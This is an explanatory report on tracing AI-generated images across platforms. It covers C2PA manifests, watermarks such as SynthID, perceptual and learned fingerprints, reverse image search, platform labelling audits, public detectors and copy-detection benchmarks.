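# Tracing AI-generated images across platforms: reverse search, archives and proof of origin

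## How a generated image travels and what counts as its origin

AI image generators produce pictures from written requests, and people then copy, crop, screenshot and repost those pictures online. Tracing such an image means finding other copies, working out the order in which they appeared, and using them to identify where the picture came from, where possible. Fact-checkers and journalists do this when somebody passes off a generated picture as a photograph of a real event. They usually use search engines that take a picture as the query, then examine the posts they find and consult web archives.

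Another approach starts when the image is created. The *provider*, the company or group that runs the generator, can attach a record to the image or hide a signal in it, so that anyone who finds a copy later can look up its source. *Provenance* is a record of where an image came from and what happened to it afterwards. A search finds copies, dates and captions, whereas a provenance scheme offers a source that people can verify. This only works if the record or signal survives as the image spreads, and often it doesn't.

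### Manifests, watermarks, fingerprints and searches

A *manifest* is a signed record that is normally stored inside the image file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body, writes the standard for manifests, which the public sees under the name Content Credentials. According to its technical specification (C2PA, 2026), a manifest contains statements about the image, a claim that lists them, and a digital signature over the claim. It also contains a cryptographic hash, a number computed from the exact contents of the file. The hash no longer matches if someone changes the picture, and the signature check fails if they change the statements.

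A *watermark* is a slight change to an image's pixels, usually invisible, that a matching detector can read. It can hold very little data. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark that carries 136 bits, or about seventeen letters of plain text. That is enough for an identifier, but a fuller record has to be stored in a separate database.

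A *fingerprint* is a short code that software computes from the content of a picture, and it changes little when someone alters the picture slightly. Nothing has to be added to the image first, so software can compute a fingerprint for any image, including a photograph from 2004. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fingerprint only helps if a database already holds another one to compare it with. A database that links fingerprints or watermark identifiers to provenance records is a *registry*.

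*Reverse image search* takes an image as the query and returns pages containing copies of it or similar images. One such engine, TinEye, computes a fingerprint of the image without using its file name or metadata, then compares it with the fingerprints in its index. It searches for cropped, edited and resized copies, and does not usually return a different picture of the same subject. This report calls such copies *variants*, a term that covers any image made from another by cropping, recompressing, overlaying, editing or extending it with AI. A *lookalike* only resembles the other image. Generators make the two harder to tell apart, because running one prompt twenty times can produce twenty pictures of much the same scene, none of which derives from any other.

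### One image, from generator to archive

In an invented example, Ana asks ChatGPT on 3 March for a realistic photograph of a flooded railway station. OpenAI puts both a C2PA manifest and a SynthID watermark in supported ChatGPT images. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a generator records in the manifest that the image is new, that AI made it, and which tool made it and when. The tool then signs the manifest and embeds it in the file. The image also has a fingerprint from the start, but this can help trace it only if somebody has stored the fingerprint. The only context is Ana's prompt and the chat around it, which other people cannot see.

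Ana downloads the file. If the export works as intended, the manifest and the watermark come along and the fingerprint stays the same. The prompt stays behind. (OpenAI does list downloading among the moments when metadata can disappear.)

On 4 March she posts the picture on a social network with the caption "made this with ChatGPT, scary how real it looks". Platforms handle the manifest differently. IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), a guide from the news industry's technical standards body, gives two examples. TikTok reads the manifest at upload and labels AI content automatically. LinkedIn shows a small "cr" pin that opens a summary of the credentials, but the image it displays contains no manifest, so a reader who saves that image and runs it through a validator won't find one. The watermark usually remains readable after resizing and recompression,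 and the fingerprint hardly changes. The post also adds context through an account name, a date and an honest caption.

On 6 March a stranger, Ben, takes a screenshot of the post. His phone saves it as a new file without any of the original manifest, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions* confirm. The screenshot does copy the image's pixels, so the watermark has a fair chance of surviving. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives durability through screenshots as one reason to use a watermark alongside the manifest. The fingerprint is less likely to match, because software computes it from the whole screenshot, including Ana's name, her caption and the app's buttons. Young and colleagues warn that fingerprints cannot recognise a shared component in two files unless the whole files are very similar.

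If Ben had photographed his screen with a C2PA-enabled camera, the camera would have signed the file as its own photograph, with no mention of AI, because it cannot distinguish a station from a screen showing one. The Content Authenticity Initiative acknowledges this limitation. Every statement in the file's manifest could be true, and a reader would still be misled.

Next Ben crops the screenshot down to the picture. If he trims only the app's frame, the fingerprint moves back towards that of Ana's file, but if he cuts into the scene, it moves away again. In laboratory tests of thirty everyday alterations, Gowal and colleagues report that their detector still found the watermark in 99.98% of images. When they combined alterations at the harshest settings, though, the detector read only about 89% of the bits correctly. That can be enough to show that a watermark is there but too little to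 recover an identifier without error correction. For a human reader, the bigger loss is probably the caption, because the crop removed Ana's statement that she made the picture with ChatGPT.

On 9 March Ben posts the result on a second platform, describing it as a photograph of a real station taken that morning. The visible context is now false. The image had already lost its manifest, and its watermark and fingerprint now go through another round of compression.

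On 10 March, a reader saves Ben's page in a web archive, which makes a *capture*, a dated copy of a web page or file. If the capture is complete, it preserves Ben's account name, caption and picture even after he deletes the post. The picture is saved as the second platform served it, so the archived copy also lacks the manifest.

A fact-checker who starts from Ben's post therefore has a picture with no manifest, but with a watermark that a detector can probably read and a fingerprint that may or may not match Ana's version. If somebody stored a copy of the manifest in a registry, the fact-checker could use either the watermark or the fingerprint to retrieve it, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes. OpenAI draws no conclusion when its public checking tool finds no signal. The picture might predate the marks, come from an unsupported product, or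 have lost its marks on the way, and the tool also finds no signal in a real photograph.

### Four meanings of "origin"

The question of where Ana's picture came from has at least four answers. ChatGPT generated it. Ana made it, in the sense that she asked for it. It first appeared in public on her account on 4 March. It has no parent image, because she started from words alone. Evidence that settles one of these often doesn't help settle the others.

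A valid manifest, a watermark or the provider's own logs can help identify the system that generated an image. Finding more copies adds nothing unless one still carries a mark or an honest caption, and a caption is only an unverified claim. Detectors that judge from appearance whether AI made a picture are a weaker substitute. Gowal and colleagues argue that even a reliable one would typically leave the specific source unknown. OpenAI now uses Google's SynthID, so the presence of that watermark alone no longer points to Google, and the detector has to determine whose version it is. OpenAI takes a positive result from its tool to mean that its tools generated *or exported* the file, so the result alone doesn't show that they generated it.

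The person who made an image is harder to identify. According to IPTC, the core C2PA standard covers how an image was made and how tools changed it, while the maker's identity goes in a separate statement that a creator or publisher can choose to add. OpenAI's checking tool does not identify the person behind an image or their reasons for making it. When a validator does display a name, it is often the name of whoever exported the file. The remaining sources are the provider's account records, which outsiders cannot normally inspect, and Ana's own admission. Whoever posted the image first is a reasonable suspect, but they may have received it from a friend.

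Searches and archives are most useful for establishing first publication, because the evidence for it consists of dated posts and captures. A manifest helps little because its timestamp records when the tool created or signed the file, which could be months before anyone published it. Searches also miss a large share of posts. TinEye does not typically add social media images to its index, as most of those sites prohibit it, so Ana's post could be public and still never appear in the results.

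The parent image matters when generation starts from an existing picture. Suppose Ana had uploaded a real photograph of the station and asked the generator only to add the water. A manifest can list that photograph as an ingredient. Without a manifest, someone has to compare the images directly. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe one method in *Efficient and Accurate Image Provenance Analysis*. They first look for images with shared content, then draw a graph in which an arrow runs from each image to the ones made from it. They use traces of JPEG compression to decide which way an arrow points, because a source image saved once has one set of traces and an edited copy saved again has two. Lai and colleagues concede that repeated rounds of editing can overlap and obscure the traces. Reposting adds more rounds.

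An image can also be made from several earlier ones. *Beyond Pixels* (2018) criticises earlier work for assuming that every family tree of images starts from a single original. Snopes' *A Guide To Performing Reverse Image Searches* describes a picture that supposedly shows Manny Pacquiao and Muhammad Ali trading punches. Google Images returned similar pictures but not that one, and Ali's pose matched his pose in another image. A search can find part of a picture even when it doesn't find the exact picture. Researchers in this area call the family tree itself "provenance", although nobody has signed or verified anything in it.

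None of the four answers shows whether a picture is true. Young and colleagues stress that readers can rely on a valid manifest only as far as they have reason to trust whoever signed it.

### What an early copy proves

The *earliest known copy* is the oldest dated copy that a search has found. Write *c* for the date of creation, *p* for the date of first publication and *k* for the date of the earliest known public copy. Then

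*c* ≤ *p* ≤ *k*

and that is nearly all a search can establish about dates. If the fact-checker finds Ben's post of 9 March, the picture existed by 9 March. If she then finds Ana's post, the limit moves back to 4 March. She has no way of knowing from the search alone that she can stop there. Nor has she learned which system made the picture, except that Ana happened to mention it.

The date a search engine displays may be even further from when an image first appeared. TinEye's *Can I sort my results?* warns that its dates record when its crawler found an image, and that the company does not know when the image first appeared on the page. Such a date still shows that the image was online by then, though it may have appeared earlier.

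A variant can help date the image it was made from. Ben's crop of 9 March shows that the fuller picture existed by then, because he needed it to make the crop. Ana's post of 4 March, however, doesn't show when Ben made his crop. A lookalike doesn't limit when the other image could have been made, so mistaking one for a variant can seriously distort a timeline.

Early copies are most useful for refuting claims. If someone reposts the picture as a flood of 15 March, the copy from 9 March shows that claim is false, whoever or whatever made the image. A copy that predates a generator's release likewise rules that generator out, but no copy's date can confirm which generator was used. To establish the earliest date the image could have been made, the fact-checker needs other evidence, such as the signed timestamp in a manifest, the release date of a known generator, or a parent image with a known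 date. All of this assumes that the dates on the copies are right.

### Why recycled photographs are easier

Reverse image search became a standard fact-checking tool when the typical fake was a real photograph with a false caption. *AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 135,838 fact checks and found that the most common manipulation was a false claim about what an image, often unaltered, depicted. AI-generated images were rare in the data until the spring of 2023 and then rose sharply. The data end in November 2023, so they describe the period when reverse search became standard but not the present mix of fakes.

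A recycled photograph has an original, taken with a camera at a particular place and time, and the first posting often names the place, the date or the photographer. TinEye advises users to sort results by oldest for this reason, and Snopes observes that a photograph's first posting will more often than not supply the right context. A fact-checker who finds that posting can use it to disprove the false caption.

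A wholly generated image may have no such original in public. Ana's picture shows a station and a flood that never existed, and no photographer took it. If she had posted it as news instead of captioning it honestly, a perfect search would lead back only to her post, where the false claim began. The file behind the post would be on her device and perhaps in the provider's records. An empty search result wouldn't help much either, since a new photograph of a real flood also has no earlier copies.

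Some generated images can be traced in the same way as recycled photographs. Ana labelled her picture honestly and Ben removed the label, so finding her post resolves the case. If a generated image started from a real photograph, there is also an original to look for. The hard case is a picture that was generated from text and first published deceptively, with its marks gone. The missing evidence can then only come from the maker or the provider, and the provider may not have kept it. Gowal and colleagues point out that storing fingerprints costs money and that false matches increase as the database grows, so a provider needs retention rules and might keep fingerprints only for a limited time.

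## Upload tests: how often metadata, watermarks and labels survive

To measure how often images lose their marks, researchers can generate pictures and videos, post them on social networks and record what is left. They know that every file came from AI, so they count any post without an AI label as a miss. A *label* is the notice that a platform displays with a post, such as "AI info" on Instagram. It belongs to the post, so an image file can lose all its marks while the label stays on the page. A label helps somebody tracing a copy only if they find the labelled post. Ben's crop would have removed the label along with Ana's caption.

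Most of these tests count labels, probably because anyone can see them. A few researchers also downloaded the files again to check which marks remained, which is more useful for tracing.

### How many posts get a label

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, has run two audits. For the first, *Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering* (October 2025), it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

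For the second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. All except Instagram had improved since October. The outcome depended partly on the device used to upload the file.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested fewer files from more generators. They asked ten popular tools for a hyperrealistic person walking down the street, which gave them nine images and eight videos. On 21 September 2026 they posted these to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from empty accounts, then checked for labels 24 hours later. YouTube took only the videos, so there were 59 uploads. The platforms labelled 36 of them (61%).

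| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | about half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |

A single upload could change the September percentages substantially. One more labelled video would have raised YouTube's figure by over twelve points. The platforms labelled 16 of 27 still-image uploads, about the same rate as for all uploads.

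Instagram's jump is too large to be due to chance, but the two tests used different generators and accounts, so they aren't a clean before-and-after comparison.

These conditions were also favourable, because the researchers posted fresh files and did not try to hide anything. Rijsbosch and colleagues separately examined posts by ordinary users, found by searching for terms such as "war", "storm" and "politician". Of the 43 realistic fakes they identified, only 14 (33%) had a platform label. Some of those fakes had presumably lost their marks before anyone uploaded them.

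### Where the label gets lost

Readers can't tell why a label is missing. The generator may not have added a manifest, or the platform may have removed it, ignored it, or read it and chosen not to show a label. These causes need different fixes and leave a fact-checker with different amounts of evidence.

Indicator found in March that Meta AI did not seem to add Content Credentials to its output, although Meta sits on the C2PA steering committee. According to IPTC's analysis of the same audit, Meta AI instead fills in Digital Source Type, a field in ordinary photo metadata that can record that AI made the picture. Instagram read that field and recognised some of the images as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

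LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%, but each missed images from a different one of the three companies. According to IPTC, LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest recognised Meta's field and OpenAI's manifests but missed Google's manifests, which use a different version of the C2PA specification and a more complex structure. The percentage doesn't show this difference, and it would have changed if Indicator had used a different mix of generators. IPTC recommends that generators write both the metadata field and a C2PA manifest. It has an interest here because it maintains the vocabulary both use, but the advice follows directly from the results.

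Which metadata a platform reads also changes quickly. In March, IPTC inferred that Instagram did not examine C2PA manifests. In September, Instagram labelled images from ChatGPT and Grok whose only AI metadata was a C2PA manifest, so it has probably started reading manifests. It also labelled an image from the generator Luma in which the researchers had found only a visible watermark, which suggests that it has another way to identify AI images. According to IPTC's guide, TikTok reads manifests at upload. It labelled the images from Gemini and Grok but not those from ChatGPT, Adobe or Runway, although images from all five had verifiable Content Credentials.

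Metadata can also disappear before the file reaches the platform. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that saving an AI-generated video to his laptop stripped the metadata that many platforms rely on. An auditor who doesn't inspect the file just before uploading it could blame the platform for a loss that happened on their own computer.

Some platforms read a manifest but display nothing. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator for its first audit that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. Display can also depend on the person posting. Young and colleagues show one credentialed image from Microsoft Designer on four platforms in February 2026. LinkedIn displayed the credentials automatically, while on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok the AI label appeared after the user opted in. One image can't show how common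 this difference is.

### What remains in the file

Somebody has to download a post and inspect it to learn whether the platform removed the manifest. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) did this with one video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The reporters confirmed that the file had Content Credentials naming OpenAI, then posted it to eight platforms with default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave any warning, in a description that viewers had to open, and the warning did not mention AI.

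Rijsbosch and colleagues repeated the exercise a year later with more files. Fifteen of their 17 originals contained machine-readable marks. When they downloaded the posts, they found that the platforms had stripped most of these marks, including from posts with a correct AI label. Only the marks that Google's and OpenAI's checkers could read survived.

TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the files it served, both as metadata and as Content Credentials. Some of the YouTube downloads also contained C2PA data. If Ana had posted on TikTok and Ben had downloaded the labelled picture instead of taking a screenshot, his copy might have included a signed statement that it contained AI media. That statement would come from TikTok, though, and wouldn't replace a lost record from the generator.

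The watermarks' survival fits the laboratory results Gowal and colleagues report for SynthID, but the field evidence is much thinner. Only three of the nine images, those from Gemini, ChatGPT and Runway, contained a SynthID watermark before upload. Ordinary users could download still images only from TikTok and X, so the finding for stills is based on at most six downloads.

Fact-checkers have also read watermarks on images that circulated widely. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that Snopes detected one in a fake hospital picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in July 2026, after people had passed screenshots between platforms. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) used a SynthID watermark to attribute a fake picture of the British home secretary to OpenAI's tools.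 These cases show that a watermark can survive real sharing, but they don't give a survival rate, because a fact-checker who finds no watermark can't tell whether the image ever had one.

Other watermarks may be less durable. Meta uses its own, Content Seal. In July 2026, Reuters tested Meta's public detector on 40 Meta AI images that the news agency had cropped to roughly a third to a half of their original size. The detector missed 22 of them (55%), Indicator reports. Meta told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. People often crop pictures, so this miss rate matters even if these crops were more severe than most.

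These tests measure only the first upload. None of them followed an image through all the steps that Ana's picture went through, from one platform through a screenshot and a crop to another platform. Losses are presumably greater over a longer chain, but multiplying the single-upload figures wouldn't give the total, because a manifest that one platform has removed can't be removed again and damage to a watermark can accumulate.

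### The public checkers

Until 2026, ordinary readers had few ways to check a suspicious picture for a hidden mark. On 19 May that year, OpenAI released a preview of a public checker that looks for a C2PA manifest and a SynthID watermark and gives a separate result for each. It has accepted audio as well as images since 31 July, and developers can now build the check into their own software.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, says that a manifest can supply the issuer, the model and the time of generation, while a watermark result may leave the model and time blank. For an image, the tool counts a manifest as a detection only if it is valid, names OpenAI as the issuer and records that AI generated the content.

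Google opened its SynthID site to everyone on 7 October 2026. Previously, only selected testers could use it, although the public could run a similar check through Google's Gemini chatbot. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents the site as a way to check for content from Google and its industry partners. It covers images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026). The list may be incomplete, since Rijsbosch and colleagues found SynthID in their Runway image.

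Users have to log in to Google's SynthID Detector, and Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that the site bars bulk queries. OpenAI sets strict rate limits on its own detection service. These restrictions help stop people from studying the detectors to defeat them, but also make it harder for outsiders to measure how well watermarks survive across thousands of posts.

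Meta and TikTok also launched checkers over the summer. Each looks for content made with its own company's tools, according to EBU (2026), an overview from the European Broadcasting Union. A fact-checker with a picture of unknown origin may therefore have to try several sites.

In August 2026, just after laws in California and the EU began to require detection tools, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined thirteen companies and ran 243 tests. Seven of the companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every image from the company's own generator. Recognising its own images is easier for a provider than identifying AI images in general, because it controls both the mark and the software that reads it.

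### Why "nothing detected" doesn't mean a photograph is real

An empty result from a checker rules out very little. OpenAI's reasons for drawing no conclusion from such a result apply to other checkers too. The image may also have come from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, and whoever runs it can decide whether to mark the output. The upload tests used companies' own services, so they provide no evidence about images from open-weight models run this way.

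SynthID was present in three of the nine September files, which allows a rough estimate of how informative a negative result is. Suppose a fact-checker receives 90 real photographs and 90 generated pictures, ten from each of the nine tools, and that no watermark is lost and no real photograph triggers the detector. The detector finds the 30 marked pictures. Of the remaining 150 images, 60, or 40%, are AI-generated. Even with a perfect detector, a negative result therefore lowers the chance that an image was generated by only ten percentage points, from 50% to 40%.

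The true figure could be better, because Google's and OpenAI's tools probably produce more than two-ninths of the generated images in circulation. It could also be worse, because people who want to deceive can choose a generator that doesn't mark its images.

OpenAI and Google describe a negative result differently. OpenAI's guide treats it as an absence of evidence and doesn't rule out that OpenAI's own tools made the image. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, used Google's site to check a picture he had made with Grok. The site found no watermark and called it "unlikely" that a SynthID partner's AI had made the picture, but added that another organisation's tools might have. That was correct, though a hurried reader might still take it as reassurance that the picture was real.

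Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the help page for the Gemini check, states that if Gemini detects no watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the image. That is too strong because, according to the same page, very simple images and minor edits might not contain a detectable watermark. EBU also saw the check miss a photograph of a screen displaying a Google AI image.

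### When the checker is wrong about a real picture

A positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. Simons writes that a SynthID watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated a file. But users see the detector's result only through a product, which can introduce errors of its own.

In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) received conflicting answers from Gemini about a single image that the White House had posted. In July Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found that the order of uploads could determine Gemini's verdict. If a user checked an unmarked image and then a watermarked video in the same chat, Gemini reported no watermark in the video. If the user started with a watermarked file, Gemini then reported a watermark in an unmarked one. Several Lead Stories staff members reproduced the pattern. A Google vice-president acknowledged the bug and said that the company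 had fixed it.

Novak ran into a different problem when he gave Gemini a generated picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with a McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly identified it as artificial, but then described an original photograph from March 2024 without the mascot. Novak could find no such photograph. It probably never existed, so anyone who believed Gemini would have searched for it in vain.

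Two weeks after the SynthID site opened, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, raised the most serious challenge to positive results. It investigated five images that politicians had shared and that Google's detector had flagged as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them denied that AI had been used. Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that the tool was at least partly at fault.

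The denials don't prove that AI had no part in the pictures. A politician may not know what staff did to a photograph before posting it, and "made or edited" covers both a wholly invented scene and a retouched background. The five cases also don't give an error rate without the number of real photographs that the detector passed correctly. But they do show that a fact-checker shouldn't call a picture fake on this result alone. The original camera file or other people's photographs of the same event would be better evidence.

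## Laboratory tests of matching altered copies

When an image has lost its manifest and no checker finds a watermark in it, software can still compare its content with that of other images. Researchers call this *copy detection*, and platforms already use it for moderation. Fernandez (2025) recounts in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* that Meta used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to flag millions of near-exact copies of known misinformation, which left human fact-checkers free to look for new claims.

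To test copy detection, researchers alter images in known ways and check whether the software can find each original in a large collection. They also search for images that aren't in the collection to see how often the software wrongly reports a match. Unlike fact-checkers tracing an image they found online, the researchers already know the correct result of each search.

### From image to match

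The software starts by turning each image into a *feature vector*, a list of numbers that describes its content. pHash, a long-established method, does this with only simple arithmetic. *MONET* (2026), a paper on building a large image dataset, describes using pHash to remove duplicates. The team converted each image to greyscale, shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels and applied a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns. pHash keeps the 64 numbers for the coarsest patterns, which capture broad areas of light and dark rather than fine detail.

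Each of those numbers becomes a single bit, 1 if it is above the median and 0 if it is below. The resulting 64 bits are the fingerprint, which researchers usually call a perceptual hash.

To compare two fingerprints, the software counts the positions where their bits differ. This count is the *Hamming distance*. The codes 10110 and 10011 differ in the third and fifth positions, so their distance is 2. If the distance is at or below a chosen threshold, the software reports a match.

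Hypha's *Similarity at scale* gives example distances for PDQ, a 256-bit hash from Meta that also uses a discrete cosine transform. Compressing an image to a fifth of its file size changed 2 bits, shrinking it changed 10, adding noise changed 14, and cropping it by ten pixels changed 18. An unrelated image differed in 120 bits, close to the 128 expected by chance. A threshold of 30 bits would accept all four altered copies and reject the unrelated image.

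Comparing a query with every image in a large collection is slow, so many systems use approximate search. They sort the stored vectors into groups of similar ones in advance and compare the query only with the most promising groups. The search misses the right image if it is in a skipped group. *MONET* used FAISS, a software library for this kind of search, to retrieve the 64 nearest neighbours of every image. Laboratory tests often use exact search instead, so their results don't account for the matches an approximate search would miss.

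### Why cropping defeats the older hashes

pHash and PDQ describe an image by its layout across the whole frame. If someone crops it, everything left in the picture moves and grows relative to the frame, and many of the bits change. A person would still recognise the picture immediately.

In the largest recent test, reported in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) compared 21 image fingerprints on 98,985 product photographs from Amazon listings. They altered 2,000 of the photographs in 35 ways and searched for the originals. The PDQ fingerprint never ranked the right original first when they cropped the image to the middle 70% of each side (about half the area) or rotated it by 15 degrees. Compression, resizing and changes of colour or brightness caused hardly any trouble for most methods.

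Learned fingerprints work much better on cropped images. Each fingerprint is a feature vector from a neural network trained to give similar vectors to differently altered versions of one image. SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), a network trained specifically to recognise copies, ranked the right original first 98% of the time after the same 70% crop. The small version of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network from Meta, did so 91% of the time without any special training on copies.

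The two networks learn somewhat different things. DINOv2 captures what an image shows, which helps when the framing changes but can also cause it to mistake a lookalike, such as a separate photograph of the same object, for a variant.

*MONET* gives a rough idea of how much the older hashes miss in practice. Its team removed about 21.6 million images with pHash, then another 5.2 million with SSCD, including flips, large crops and colour changes that pHash had missed. SSCD also made mistakes that pHash sometimes avoided. Two bar charts drawn from the same template, with unrelated titles and data, had an SSCD similarity score of 0.92, well above the team's cut-off of 0.75. Their pHash codes differed in 20 of 64 bits, so pHash correctly treated them as different images.

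### DinoHash, a fingerprint for generated images

*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) presents DinoHash, a learned hash designed for tracing the output of image generators. In the proposed system, a provider hashes every image it makes and stores the hashes in an encrypted registry.

DinoHash begins with DINOv2, which turns an image into 768 numbers. Principal component analysis reduces these to 96 by finding the directions along which the training images vary most and recording the image's position along each one. Whitening then puts the 96 numbers on a common scale, and together the two steps remove the correlations between them. Finally, DinoHash converts each positive number to 1 and each negative number to 0.

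The hash is 12 bytes long, so the hashes of 100 billion images would take up 1.2 terabytes. The full SSCD vectors for the same images, at 2,048 bytes each, would take up about 205 terabytes.

Singhi and colleagues also wanted the hash to withstand deliberate attacks. An attacker who knows the network can calculate pixel changes that are too small for people to notice but flip many of the hash's bits. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers create attacked images during training and teach the network to handle them correctly. Singhi and colleagues first rewarded the network for giving an image and its attacked version the same hash, but it learned to give every image the same hash, which made the hash useless. They solved this by keeping a copy of the original network and training the new one to reproduce the original's hash even when the image had been attacked.

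Afterwards DinoHash scored 62.0% under a weaker attack and 64.8% under a stronger one. NeuralHash, which Apple developed to detect child abuse images, and Stable Signature, a watermark from Meta, both scored 0.1% or less. Singhi and colleagues label the measure only "performance", and DinoHash, oddly, did slightly better against the stronger attack, so the gap between the methods is probably more informative than the exact figures.

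For ordinary alterations, they used a million images from DiffusionDB, a public collection of generated images and prompts. They imitated a screenshot by cutting 20% off each side, which leaves 36% of the area, and compressing the rest heavily. Then they applied one of four further changes:

- a brightness shift of up to 30%
- a contrast shift of up to 30%
- a Gaussian blur
- a median filter, which smooths out fine detail

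In the detection test they also erased a square from each image and added ten random characters of text.

The main measure was *bit accuracy*, the share of bits that stay the same after the alteration. Singhi and colleagues report that DinoHash improved average bit accuracy by 12% over earlier methods. They write that all the methods were about equally robust to the brightness and contrast shifts, but that DinoHash was significantly more robust overall than NeuralHash and Stable Signature. The other baseline, an older watermark called DCT-DWT, performed close to random.

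Outperforming a DCT-DWT watermark is weak evidence that the hash outperforms current watermarks. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a watermark of this type and found that only 51.8% of its bits were correct after ordinary JPEG compression, barely better than guessing. *DINOHash*, a 2025 workshop abstract about the same hash, describes watermarks as "easily broken by compression, cropping, or model leaks", but the claim about compression is out of date. Of the 25 watermark settings that Kazempourradi and colleagues tried on images, 18 kept at least 95% of their bits after the same compression and met the other requirements for the ranking. Cropping still broke several, but one watermark kept 96.4% of its bits when only a quarter of the image remained.

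### How often two unrelated images match

Two unrelated images always agree on some bits by chance, so somebody has to decide how many matching bits are enough. Singhi and colleagues calculate the risk by treating each of the 96 bits as a fair coin toss, independent of the rest. Two unrelated hashes then agree on 48 bits on average. The chance that they agree on at least *t* bits is

P(*X* ≥ *t*) = [C(96, *t*) + C(96, *t* + 1) + … + C(96, 96)] / 2⁹⁶

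where *X* is the number of matching bits and C(96, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* positions out of 96. Multiplying this chance by the number of stored images gives the expected number of false matches in one search.

| Bits that must match | Chance per comparison | Expected false matches among 100 billion images |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ | about 48,500 |
| 80 | 1.04 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 1 |
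| 88 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ | about 0.0000002 |

With a threshold of 80 matching bits, a false match happens about once in 100 billion comparisons, so a search of 100 billion images would produce about one on average. Raising the threshold to 88 would practically eliminate false matches but would reject many real copies. A copy that kept 85% of its bits would match on about 82, which passes the threshold of 80 but not 88.

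The multiplication works even if the stored images resemble one another, provided that the chance per comparison is the true average. But the coin-toss assumption used to calculate that chance does not hold, because the bits of real images are not random. Many images share a composition, such as a dark object in the middle of a pale background, which sets many of the bits at once.

pHash shows how large the error can be. If its 64 bits were independent coin tosses, two unrelated hashes would differ by at most one bit with a chance of 65/2⁶⁴, or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. The 121 million images in *MONET*'s merged pool form about 7.3 × 10¹⁵ pairs, so anyone relying on the arithmetic would expect roughly 0.03 such pairs in the entire pool. The team found whole clusters of them. In one cluster, a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each a small object on a plain background, had hashes one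 bit apart.

Whitening helps DinoHash but doesn't solve the problem, because it only removes correlations between the 96 numbers as measured on the training images. Uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other, and the correlations can return with a different set of images. Generated images may be especially hard because DINOv2 describes what a picture shows, so pictures made from one prompt are likely to have far closer hashes than random images.

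Singhi and colleagues measured how often DinoHash recognised altered copies, but used the formula to estimate the rate of false matches, which was too low to measure. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) reports a collision rate of 0.00% for DinoHash on sampled pairs of different images. The rates in that test are multiples of 0.05%, which suggests about 2,000 pairs per hash. A sample of that size is too small to distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in 100 billion.

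Kazempourradi and colleagues set their thresholds using real photographs instead of assuming that a hash's bits are independent. They allowed one false match per ten million comparisons. If DinoHash's bits were independent, a threshold of 74 matching bits would be strict enough. In the test, DinoHash ranked the right original first for 76.9% of the altered images, but only 23.7% also passed the threshold set on real photographs. This is probably because different product photographs often had similar hashes, so the threshold had to be higher.

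Product photographs are a hard test for this because so many show one object on a white background, and DinoHash might do better on more varied images. The result also applies only to the 96-bit hash. The project now recommends a 512-bit version as its main model and keeps 96 bits for a smaller one, according to its release page, proteus-photos' *DINOHash*. A longer hash gives finer control over the threshold, but it wouldn't stop lookalikes from having similar hashes.

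### Copy-detection benchmarks

The best-known benchmark is the Image Similarity Challenge, a 2021 contest in which entrants had to match altered images against a collection of one million. Its organisers scored entries by micro-average precision. They put the proposed matches for all queries into a single list, ordered by confidence, and measured how highly the correct ones ranked. A perfect score is 1. Because all queries share one list, a confident false match for one image lowers the score for the whole test. A follow-up in 2023, the Video Similarity Challenge, covered copied video clips.

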